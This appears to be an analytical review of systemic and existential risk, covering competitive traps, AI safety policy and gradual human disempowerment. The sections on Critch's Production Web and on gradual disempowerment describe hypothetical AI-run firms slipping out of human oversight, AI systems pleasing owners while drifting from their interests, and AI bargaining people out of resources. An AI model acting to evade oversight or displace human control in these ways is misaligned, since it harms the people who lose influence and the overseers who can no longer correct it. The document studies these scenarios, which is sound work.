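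Suppose a government hires 100 safety inspectors, who prevent 50 accidents a year. A second hundred prevents another 20, and a third hundred prevents five more. An annual report could still show a respectable average of 25 accidents prevented per hundred inspectors, even though the third hundred prevented only a tenth as many as the first. Dismissing the third hundred would also be hard to defend, because five more accidents would happen each year.

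Tainter's best-known case is the Western Roman Empire. Conquest paid for itself at first, since each defeated enemy had treasure to seize. The empire then had to pay to garrison and govern its provinces, mainly from taxes on each year's harvest. In emergencies, emperors put less silver in the coins and later raised taxes, until many subjects had little reason to defend the state.

Manheim and Tainter describe nearly opposite ways a society can end up with little in reserve when something unexpected happens. In Manheim's account, companies remove spare capacity to save money, so their systems look cheap and efficient until they fail. In Tainter's, governments spend more and more on solutions, so the strain should show up in their budgets long before a collapse.

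Diminishing returns don't make collapse inevitable. A new energy source or invention can raise the returns on complexity again, as Tainter accepted, and fossil fuels did this on an enormous scale. His theory is also hard to test because, as with Perrow's, there is no agreed unit for measuring complexity.

He did not regard collapse as purely a disaster either, because people may be better off when they no longer have to support an expensive state. But he thought other countries would take over or prop up any modern country that fell apart, so any future collapse would have to be worldwide. No worldwide collapse has ever happened, so no precedent supports this prediction.

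### From local shocks to global catastrophe

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) brings many of these ideas together. It uses the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough guide to what counts as a global catastrophe. It avoids the term "existential risk", so its framework mainly concerns whether ordinary practice could lead to a global catastrophe, and only partly whether the harm would be permanent.

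Their framework keeps hazards and vulnerability, and they stress that many hazards come from human society itself, including nuclear weapons and climate change. They add two further elements:

- **Amplification** is the process by which a shock does far more damage than its direct impact. In March 2021 one container ship blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade income.
- **Latent risk** lies dormant until conditions change. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, for example, but if the spraying suddenly stopped, temperatures would rise very quickly.

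Amplification explains why a hazard's location can matter more than its size. Much of the world's important infrastructure clusters near volcanoes, so even a modest eruption could disrupt trade or communications far away. The planners need not have been careless, because a busy shipping route is a sensible place for a port or cable even with a volcano nearby. Human reactions can also amplify a shock. Arnscheidt and colleagues report that trade restrictions, like the export bans imagined earlier, usually push food prices up further.

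They attribute the growth of these dangers to local selection. Companies and governments keep the practices that work for them, whether or not those practices are good for the world. Manheim makes a similar argument about companies that buy too little resilience, but theirs also covers how hazards are created.

Not everyone who creates a hazard is following accepted practice. Arnscheidt and colleagues attribute more than 70 per cent of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions to 78 fossil fuel producers, and they say that fossil fuel companies misled the public for decades. Selling legal fuel to willing customers was normal business, but a disinformation campaign breached accepted standards. They also warn that talk of a "global system" can hide who was responsible.

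### How connection helps and harms

Connection also protects people. A region whose harvest fails can buy food from elsewhere, and a country short of doctors or spare parts can ask for help. Arnscheidt and colleagues accept this but argue that connection makes small shocks less dangerous and large ones more dangerous. They borrow a comparison with 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

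The same thing can happen with food. Suppose each of ten towns grows 110 units in a normal year and needs 95 to feed its residents. A bad harvest halves a town's crop to 55. The towns can each keep their own food, divide the total equally, or follow a rationing plan that feeds as many towns as possible.

| Towns with a bad harvest | Towns short of food if each keeps its own | If all share equally | If they follow the rationing plan |
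|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 1 |

With three bad harvests, the towns have 935 units in total. Equal shares of 93.5 leave all ten slightly short. The plan gives nine towns 95 units each and leaves 80 for the tenth, so it does better than isolation every time. The worst result therefore depends on how the towns divide a shortage as well as on trade between them. The plan might be very hard to carry out, because one town has to accept the whole shortfall and the others may stop sharing before the towns agree on which one.

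### Is the world becoming more fragile?

Arnscheidt and colleagues say there are signs that vulnerability to global catastrophe has been increasing. They point to closer connections between countries, less diversity and greater reliance on advanced technology. The number of air passengers, for example, rose from 2 billion in 2000 to 4 billion in 2019. Trade in food has grown substantially, and food production increasingly depends on a few staple grains, companies and countries.

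These figures measure how connected or uniform the world is, but fragility also depends on how well people can respond. More flights can spread a virus faster, but they can also deliver medicines and equipment. Industrial farming made most people dependent on fertiliser and machinery, but also greatly increased the food supply. Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge such benefits and still judge that the three trends make the worst outcomes more likely and more severe. They may be right, but their 2025 review does not calculate the net effect.

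The old family farm that Manheim uses for comparison is a doubtful standard for the same reason. A drought or a wet summer affected neighbouring farms at the same time, although he says many other risks did not, and there was often no way to bring in enough food from outside. Poor, isolated farming communities could therefore be very fragile even though they were simple.

Connections in a power grid can both spread a failure and help end it, as a blackout in 2025 showed. On 28 April, a disturbance spread through linked equipment in the Iberian grid and cut off most of mainland Spain and Portugal within seconds. Grid operators had restored nearly all supply by the next morning, partly with electricity from France and Morocco.

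Even a long record of quick recoveries would not show whether the world is becoming more fragile, because an increasingly fragile world could also recover well from mild crises. The fragility would become apparent only after a shock large enough to overwhelm outside help.

Measuring the reserves directly would give better evidence. Governments could track how many weeks of food and fuel a country holds, how many of its suppliers are truly independent, and how long hospitals or water companies could work without the internet. They could also disconnect a service for a day and time its recovery, much as regulators test whether banks could survive a crash. If reserves kept falling while dependence grew and recovery took longer, that would be good evidence of rising fragility. Passenger numbers and trade volumes can't show this, because they would also rise in a resilient world.

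## How competition keeps a harmful practice in place

Measuring fragility would help only if people acted on the results. Farmers planted a dangerous kind of corn partly because they hadn't recognised the danger, but competition can keep a practice going even when everyone involved knows it is harmful.

Suppose an industry has 21 firms. A firm that adopts a new practice gains 10 and causes each of the other 20 to lose 1. The table shows how one firm fares.

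| | No other firm adopts | 10 others adopt | All 20 others adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| This firm adopts | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| This firm refuses | 0 | −10 | −20 |

A firm ends up 10 better off by adopting, whatever the others do. But when all 21 adopt, each gains 10 from its own adoption and loses 20 from the others', so each ends at −10. If none had adopted, each would be at 0.

Publishing this table in the trade press would not change any firm's best choice. A firm that stopped alone would fall from −10 to −20, while each of its rivals would rise to −9. It might then go bankrupt or sell itself to a rival, leaving only firms that use the practice.

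Any 12 of the firms would do slightly better by agreeing to stop together, since each would end at −9. But the nine firms outside the agreement would each end at 2, and any member could gain 10 by breaking it. The agreement would therefore need monitoring and a penalty of more than 10. A government could provide both if the firms couldn't avoid them by moving to another country.

Banks that sell assets in a crisis face a similar choice, but they have only hours or days to make it. Firms that keep up a harmful practice because of competition may have years to negotiate, so anyone who predicts that the practice will last has to explain why the firms never agree to end it.

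Bostrom is one of several writers who have described traps of this kind. His paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" calls a vulnerability "Type-2b" when very many actors each have reason to do slight damage and the combined damage is devastating. His example is an imagined planet that warms far more than ours does for the same emissions. A deal would be much harder to reach there than among 21 firms, because billions of people would have to change what they do.

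Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the term "structural risk" for danger that comes from how actors relate to each other, such as deep distrust between two armed states. Yudkowsky writes about "inadequate equilibria", in which a society gets stuck with a bad arrangement because nobody can do better by changing alone. The 21 firms are in such an equilibrium when they all adopt the practice. Structural risks and inadequate equilibria can both be quite minor, whereas Type-2b is catastrophic by definition. Defining Type-2b does not show that a real example exists.

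### Robust agent-agnostic processes

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how a trap like this could end in human extinction. Critch, an AI researcher, defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that tends to play out the same way no matter which agents carry out its steps.

His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is also agent-agnostic, because different people can lead without changing where the group ends up. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

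Critch's main example is a story he calls the Production Web. Software companies start selling an AI tool that recommends better business decisions, and managers find it can run their staff directly. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies then increasingly trade with each other in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, until they can operate without anyone outside their network. One of them develops a similar tool for engineering, and within a few years software and robots have replaced nearly all the workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

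Goods become abundant and very cheap. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Lawyers struggle to show any harm, because the main test in competition law is whether consumers benefit. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

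Critch tells the story in four versions:

| Version | How it starts | How human institutions lose control |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Software takes over management, then engineering | Companies trade in digital currencies, which leave auditors little to examine |
| 1b | Software takes over engineering, then management | As in 1a |
| 1c | As in 1a | Banks automate to keep up, and countries relax their rules to attract automated companies |
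| 1d | Automated organisations that broker deals in a new digital currency multiply within months | They win people over with favourable news and free homes before governments can coordinate |

Version 1c is the most relevant to institutions, because regulators initially respond sensibly. They demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how that spending benefits society. But some countries adopt looser rules, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose influence, so governments end up in the same position as the 21 firms. By the time citizens ask for a shutdown, shutting the companies down would mean civil war against them and everyone who depends on them.

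In every version, automation increases, human control declines and people eventually die out, whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether automated rivals replace the banks or the banks automate themselves. Critch attributes this to competitive pressure to produce, which he describes as a control loop, or feedback that returns a system to its course, as a thermostat does. He warns against treating the process itself as an agent.

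This is why correcting one company would not be enough. If a board discovered the danger and shut its company down, competitors could take over its customers and continue. Critch proposes two kinds of remedy, both arguably necessary. One is to make sure every company's AI strongly prefers not to push humans aside. The other is to reduce the competitive pressure, though he admits nobody has worked out what level would be tolerable.

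His second example is a war between two countries that each threaten total retaliation if their monitoring systems detect an attack. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other, people are under public orders to retaliate when the system reports an attack. In both versions, a malfunction starts the war. More reliable detectors would make this less likely, but the danger would remain as long as each country relied on threats to deter the other.

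Critch also thinks some robust processes are good. For instance, the routines of high-reliability organisations can keep a dangerous operation safe even as staff come and go.

The companies in the Production Web mostly follow accepted practice. They buy better software, pay their former workers well and stay within competition law. But the story is an illustration. One writer made up all four versions and built the same assumptions into each, so their shared ending is not evidence that real economies would end that way. A reviewer of the post on LessWrong, an online forum, pointed out that nearly all the scenarios assume that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may rebel.

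### If every company serves its owners

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what their users want, raised a more basic objection in the comments, asking why a company that faithfully serves its shareholders would ever come to value production for its own sake. Such a company would also automate, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as possible, but it would then use the proceeds for its shareholders, who need food and air. Christiano argued that competition may force a company to produce and invest heavily, but it does not determine what the company eventually does with its wealth.

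Christiano also thought that looking after people would cost very little. Suppose the average actor reinvests 99 per cent of its income, while one that spends more on human needs reinvests 95 per cent. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the second actor's share of it would have fallen by about half. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction of income reinvested, the fall is closer to a third, which slightly strengthens his point.

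Critch replied that alignment, the degree to which an AI system does what people want, is never perfect. A system that gets each decision right 99.99 per cent of the time is almost certain to make a mistake in a million decisions. He imagined an automated chief executive that regularly checks its plans with the board. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without consulting it, even after the system warns that its decisions will suit the board less well. Every board wishes the others would stop giving their systems this freedom, but the boards never reach an agreement.

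Christiano replied that a system is clearly misaligned if it keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want. He saw the Production Web as mainly a story about badly built AI. He accepted that even a well-aligned system would not necessarily be good at bargaining.

Critch agreed that supporting humans would cost little in the long run, but feared that companies interested only in power would win early on. In one of his examples, a ruthless business culture makes one country more productive, and a rival country copies it to keep up. Simple goals such as expansion may also be easier to cooperate on than complicated ones such as human welfare. Christiano did not see why this would happen. An American manufacturer that shared its methods freely with Chinese competitors would lose money, so competition should discourage that kind of cooperation.

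Another commenter doubted that governments would let the process continue to its end. A few large powers produce much of the world's output, and they have regulated companies and fought wars over far smaller threats than extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn them in time. Critch still estimated, though not from data, at least a 10 per cent chance that competing cultures would give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century.

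Critch is right only if AI is good enough for companies to keep using it but too unreliable to protect people without supervision. Supervision also has to be expensive enough to put a careful company at a serious disadvantage, and companies and governments have to keep failing to agree as the damage becomes visible. Christiano has to assume that developers can, at little cost, make AI reliable enough to keep serving its owners when nobody is checking. He also has to assume that property rights will hold, so that the wealth still reaches people.

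In the example of the 21 firms, even a firm that served its shareholders perfectly would adopt the practice, because they would be 10 better off. But if adopting gained a firm only 0.5, any two firms would benefit from agreeing to stop together, since each would give up 0.5 and avoid a loss of 1. So if Christiano is right that human needs take few resources to meet, companies are also more likely to reach an agreement.

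Critch agreed with a commenter that the Production Web story is not very plausible if either the AI is well aligned or people coordinate well. The story therefore requires a technical failure as well as competition, and companies that merely follow sound practice would not bring it about. People could also gradually lose influence because institutions no longer need them, a milder outcome that does not require companies to destroy the oxygen supply.

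### The Lethal Reality Hypothesis

*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, a 2026 LessWrong post, extends the argument to every civilisation and technology. It proposes that "extinctive pressure" makes extinction the default outcome. Resisting this pressure takes continuous effort, and those who make the effort lose out to those who don't. The author compares survival to sailing against the wind in a race, which is possible but slower than turning round.

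The post illustrates this with Cthulhu, a fictional sea monster. Suppose everyone accepts good evidence that Cthulhu will wake in about 200 years and destroy humanity unless people cooperate and spend a large but affordable sum to stop him. The post predicts that they almost certainly won't. A leader who spends money on stopping Cthulhu loses to one who spends it on growth, weapons or popular welfare programmes, and a scientist who studies the monster could publish more by studying something else.

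The post argues that competition will rarely reward preparing for an extinction, because an extinction happens once and leaves no survivors to learn from it. Natural selection produces defences against some other dangers, such as infections, because they are common and usually survivable, so animals with better immune systems have more offspring.

The post adds that even a small risk of extinction, repeated every century, makes extinction almost certain eventually. Like Manheim's fragile world, this argument does not support the proposed mechanism, because a constant risk would have the same result without competition.

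It also uses a result about processes in which each shock multiplies what is already there. In the simplest case, the long-run growth rate of a single history is

μ − ½σ²

where μ is the growth rate of the average over many possible histories and σ² measures how much growth varies. For example, something that is equally likely to grow by 50 per cent or shrink by 40 per cent in a year grows by 5 per cent on average. But one good year and one bad year leave it at 90 per cent of its starting size. A civilisation has only one history, so large swings could ruin it even if the average looks good. The author concedes that, taken at face value, this reasoning would doom every species, and concludes only that survival requires a strong corrective mechanism.

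Almost any goal requires staying alive, which gives intelligent people a reason to protect civilisation whatever else they want. The author accepts that this would defeat the hypothesis if it worked in practice, but doubts that enough people would act on it soon enough. The author also argues that making everyone cleverer wouldn't help, because those who ignore the danger would become cleverer too.

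A commenter objected that the post assumes nearly perfect competition and no foresight. Real societies combine competition with organised cooperation. For example, governments agreed to phase out CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Caution is also not always a competitive disadvantage. A country that prepares for pandemics has fewer of them, and defensive technology can have profitable uses. Unrelated goals aren't necessarily opposed, so people can often pursue both.

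The author replied that much of this could easily be correct, but that a few threats without early warnings would be enough to cause extinction. The post opens with a warning that the full model can easily be wrong.

The hypothesis is weakest on how strong the competitive pressure is. By the same arithmetic as in Christiano's example, a country that diverted 1 per cent of its reinvestment to survival would lose only about 9 per cent of its share while the world economy grew 10,000-fold. That loss is real but hardly enough to remove the country from the competition. The post's argument depends on cases in which survival takes far more of a country's reinvestment, or in which a small early lead decides the outcome. Some AI developers believe that a small early lead will decide their own race.

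### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, which it has published since 2023, is a recent test of whether competition can weaken a safety commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if it couldn't put those measures in place.

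Anthropic dropped that general pledge in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, and gave a "collective action problem" as the reason. The total risk depends on several developers. Anthropic argues that if one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

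In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) described three further difficulties. First, its thresholds for dangerous abilities had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but these results were not enough to show that the danger was high, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Second, governments had acted slowly on AI safety. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

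The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when competition is most dangerous.

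The change was smaller than it might appear. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote in the earlier policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent protection. They also note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. The new policy starts from looser future requirements, which Anthropic will tighten if others do more or if it has a clear lead, instead of starting from strict ones that it could relax if others did less.

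Williams and Freund, writing for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own commitments in response. But they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and on balance they prefer an honest statement to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also value the regular risk reports that the new policy requires, although these still depend largely on Anthropic assessing itself.

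This is good evidence that a developer's safety commitments can depend on what its competitors do, because the policy states this openly. It is much weaker evidence that competition forced the change. The company itself said that the situation it feared had not happened, and that uncertain tests and slow governments also played a part. A company that found its pledge too expensive could have given the same explanation.

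In the 21-firm example, a firm that stops alone loses 10 but makes each rival 1 better off. Anthropic goes further, suggesting that stopping alone could leave the world less safe. This would be true only if its research and influence reduced the danger by more than its own models add to it, and the policy contains no attempt to measure whether they do.

The same reasoning could mislead a whole industry, because each developer might honestly report that its models add little to the danger posed by everyone else's while the total danger keeps rising. The policy partly guards against this. If Anthropic relies heavily on such a comparison, it has to publish an analysis of its competitors and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. It also promises to disclose when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms.

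Competition has also sometimes improved safety rules. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have now done so. Competition also did not prevent developers from pausing some of their work later in 2026.

The change counts as a case where accepted practice was "followed", but only weakly, because the company wrote the standard and can rewrite it. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists four more revisions after February. No one had shown, either, that the practice in question, building ever more capable models, had already caused a joint harm on the scale that the policy is meant to prevent. A better test would be what the company does if it gains a clear lead, because a rival's progress would then no longer be a reason to continue.

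## How replacing people with AI could loosen institutions' ties to human interests

Replacing staff with cheaper software is ordinary business practice. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that if enough companies, ministries and media organisations did this, people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture. This could happen without any AI system being hostile, and while the economy kept growing. Critch's Production Web scenario ends with companies destroying what people need to live, but gradual disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

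### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on course deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without meaning to, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
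4. These systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect each other, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, which would be an existential catastrophe.

Most of the argument rests on the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and the customer has money to spend mainly because he or she works too. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output, and pay for labour has been about 60 per cent for over a century. (The two figures overlap, because workers spend much of their pay.)

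Governments also need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator's police can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. Culture depends on people too. An ideology that ruined every community that adopted it would run out of followers, but AI systems could keep spreading it without human followers.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be different because it may compete with people at nearly every mental task, including those in any new jobs that automation creates.

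It is hard to test how much being needed protects people because, as the paper puts it, "we have never seen its absence." But history shows that being needed isn't enough. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved workers and still treated them brutally. Being needed protects people only if they can use it as leverage by refusing to cooperate.

### From automation to lost leverage

Suppose an accounting firm finds that AI can do most of its audits. Its rivals have already cut their prices, so it has to cut its own. Training an accountant takes years, whereas copying a trained AI system takes only computing power, and software avoids the payroll taxes and workplace rules that come with employing people. Once the firm expects to automate, it has little reason to train junior staff, so ten years later it may have no experienced accountants if it wants to go back to using people.

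The table gives an invented example of what could happen to a country's taxes if most firms did this. The government taxes wages at 40 per cent and profits at 20 per cent, and automation doubles the size of the economy.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Profits | 40 | 180 |
| Tax on wages | 24 | 8 |
| Tax on profits | 8 | 36 |
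| Total tax revenue | 32 | 44 |

The government is richer than before, so its total revenue shows no sign of trouble. But the share that comes from taxes on wages has fallen from three quarters to less than a fifth. A general strike would once have cut off most of the government's income, whereas now the automated firms would keep working and paying tax. The government also gains less from keeping its citizens educated and healthy, and it loses less by ignoring them.

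Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which rely mainly on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a "token tax" on AI, uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after people. It wrongly includes Saudi Arabia and Oman, along with Venezuela, among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Saudi and Omani citizens have a comfortable standard of living but little political power.

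Oil money doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still taxes wages heavily. The comparison is therefore better evidence that having its own income can keep a government from becoming accountable than that such income would make an established democracy stop being accountable.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, puts the idea of leverage into a bargaining model. People and AI systems divide a fixed stock of resources. If the AI does not care about people at all, it will agree to leave them better off than they were before AI only if

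x < (1 − θ) + γ

Here x is the share of resources people need to live as well as before, and θ is the fraction of its output that the AI could produce without them. The term γ is the loss people could impose on the AI if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources.

Suppose people need 20 per cent of the resources. If the AI would lose 30 per cent of its output without them, it gains by giving them that share. If it would lose only 10 per cent, it won't do so unless people can also threaten to reduce its output by more than another 10 per cent. Even when a deal is possible, an AI in a strong bargaining position may give people less than they need. If several groups can supply the same input, the AI can make them compete, so the owners of a scarce input such as chips may have more leverage than millions of workers.

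The model also covers AI that remains a tool, in which case the other party is whoever controls it. But Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will depend less on people and threats against it will matter less.

When people lose leverage in one system, they can lose it in others too. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes, and AI companies could do the same to weaken rules that protect workers. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this loss starts in culture, where people form the values they use to govern everything else. As evidence, it says social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. But the work it cites dates from 2014, and researchers still disagree about how large these effects are.

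### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome for each system:

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People stay prosperous but control a shrinking share of resources | People struggle to afford food, land and energy |
| Culture | Human culture flourishes but becomes marginal | Culture works against people or means nothing to them |
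| State | People still vote, but AI systems do most of the governing | The state ignores or suppresses people |

Disempowerment is existential if the loss is drastic and permanent, so even relative disempowerment could qualify. People could live in comfort and still suffer an existential catastrophe if they could never again decide what their civilisation did. A decade of hunger after which people regained control would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one. Kulveit and colleagues regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential, and they think absolute disempowerment could lead to extinction.

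*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a similar test, requiring that people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way of restoring it. By this test, a country that lets AI run its tax office but could take the work back has lost very little. Applying the test also requires judging which kinds of influence matter, since most individuals already have almost no say in how the world economy develops.

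*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) compares this work with earlier distinctions by Bales. In "incapacitation", AI undermines people's power to get what they want. In "disenfranchisement", AI plays the key role in deciding humanity's future. Relative disempowerment is closer to disenfranchisement, which is easier to overlook because it can happen without people noticing any drop in their standard of living.

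Kulveit and colleagues say the loss would be effectively irreversible because people would no longer have the economic or political power to undo it. They give reasons to fear this outcome, which is one possible form of lock-in, but don't demonstrate that it would happen.

### Many small harms and one shock

Other slow routes to catastrophe end in a breakdown. In one, which the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until some shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts this with the "decisive" route, in which a single superintelligent system causes the disaster abruptly.

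Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos and propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Criminals can break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments can't coordinate a response because they are busy with their own crises and nobody trusts official information. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

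In both Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues, no AI system needs to plan the outcome, and problems spread between the economy and politics. But society stops working in Kasirzadeh's account, while a society whose people have lost power to AI might work extremely well, with low crime and efficient public services.

The two dangers would therefore need different monitoring. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share data, much as financial regulators track systemic risk. These bodies might notice a rise in outages, fraud or unrest, but a society could gradually become relatively disempowered without failing any of their tests.

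The accumulative hypothesis also supports less directly the claim that normal practice can cause an existential catastrophe. Mass automation is accepted practice, but many of the other harms in its scenario come from criminals, terrorists and governments that abuse their powers, and an attack finally triggers the catastrophe. The hypothesis fits better with the more modest claim that ordinary decisions can leave society less able to withstand some other hazard.

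Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilisation, and points to the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects. The pandemic shows that disruption can reach almost every country, but it is poor evidence that a worldwide collapse would be permanent, because most economies recovered within a few years.

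### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both accounts portray society as far too passive, because they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as resistance and conflict. English textile workers, for example, broke power looms in 1811–12, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise.

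People also act on what they believe is happening. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. With AI, a widely accepted warning that people will lose control could have the opposite effect, by leading them to prevent it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions are strong enough to redirect AI development. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, for example, has stronger protections for workers than the United States, while the Chinese government has tighter control over companies and public debate.

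This is a good criticism, although Jedlička overstates it slightly. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative route allows for partial recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, but expect that governments with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it early. They also propose regulation and taxes to slow the process. But they don't describe the political struggle that would come before governments had that much power.

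The historical examples are mixed too. By Jedlička's account, the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed scripts. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed while employers and governments still depend on people. This makes his point about anticipation especially important, because people who react to what they expect AI to do may act before they lose the power to change it.

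People may also see no reason to act. In a scenario from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), automation at first makes people's lives better, so they don't revolt. Most displaced workers receive generous severance pay or find casual work. Countries agree to limit automation, but those that cheat gain an economic advantage and the agreements fail. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests that governments might keep responding to visible emergencies while people's role in the economy slowly shrank.

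These imagined futures show only that resistance might not come, but they explain why differences between countries may offer limited protection. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies would be those where people had the least influence.

Jedlička accepts that societies' past success in correcting themselves does not guarantee that they will succeed again. He also thinks gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that a failed uprising might strengthen the existing order. His critique is a reason to think smooth, worldwide disempowerment is less likely, but people could still end up disempowered after years of conflict.

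### Ownership, redistribution and AI advisers

People who no longer earn wages could still own shares in the companies that replaced them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes human-owned corporations for AI agents, points out that someone must receive the returns from automation. Human owners could spend that money on what people want, so businesses would still have a reason to provide it.

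Kulveit and colleagues reply with an example from Millidge. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. If a family's wealth grows by 2 per cent a year while the economy grows by 10 per cent, after 30 years the family is about 80 per cent richer, but its share of the economy has fallen by roughly nine tenths.

The example is less worrying for someone who owns a small part of every company and reinvests the income, since their wealth would grow with the economy. But many people own almost nothing, and those who live on their investments can't reinvest everything. In the simulations in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), deeper automation concentrated wealth further and faster, although the model was built to tie concentration to the share of income that goes to capital. Foreign ownership also shrank the tax base,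 which would make it harder for a government to help people with no shares.

Governments could tax the owners and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this would only shift people's dependence from employers to the state. The state would gain influence over people at a time when it needed them less and they had lost their economic influence over it.

Retired people are a partial counterexample, because democracies spend heavily on their pensions even though they pay no tax on wages. They get this support partly because they vote, which suggests that elections can protect people whose work nobody needs. But today's pensioners also have the support of workers who expect to retire, and governments still depend on those workers. Nobody knows whether elections would be enough if almost nobody's work were needed.

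A legal right to an income would help if someone reliably enforced it. Mohseni argues that once people have no leverage, either an AI system that cared about them would have to enforce it, or the limits would have to be built into the AI itself. He recommends securing commitments while people can still halt the development of more independent AI.

Reliable AI advisers might also help people protect their interests. One of Critch's critics expected honest advisers to warn governments in time. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, since they recommend developing AI delegates that represent people faithfully and can keep up with competitors. But they don't think it is enough for each AI system to do what its designers intend.

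Honest advice to each of the 21 firms, for example, would still lead them all to adopt the harmful practice. Advisers could help the firms negotiate an agreement to stop, but couldn't enforce it. Advisers also can't replace the leverage workers lose when employers no longer need their labor.

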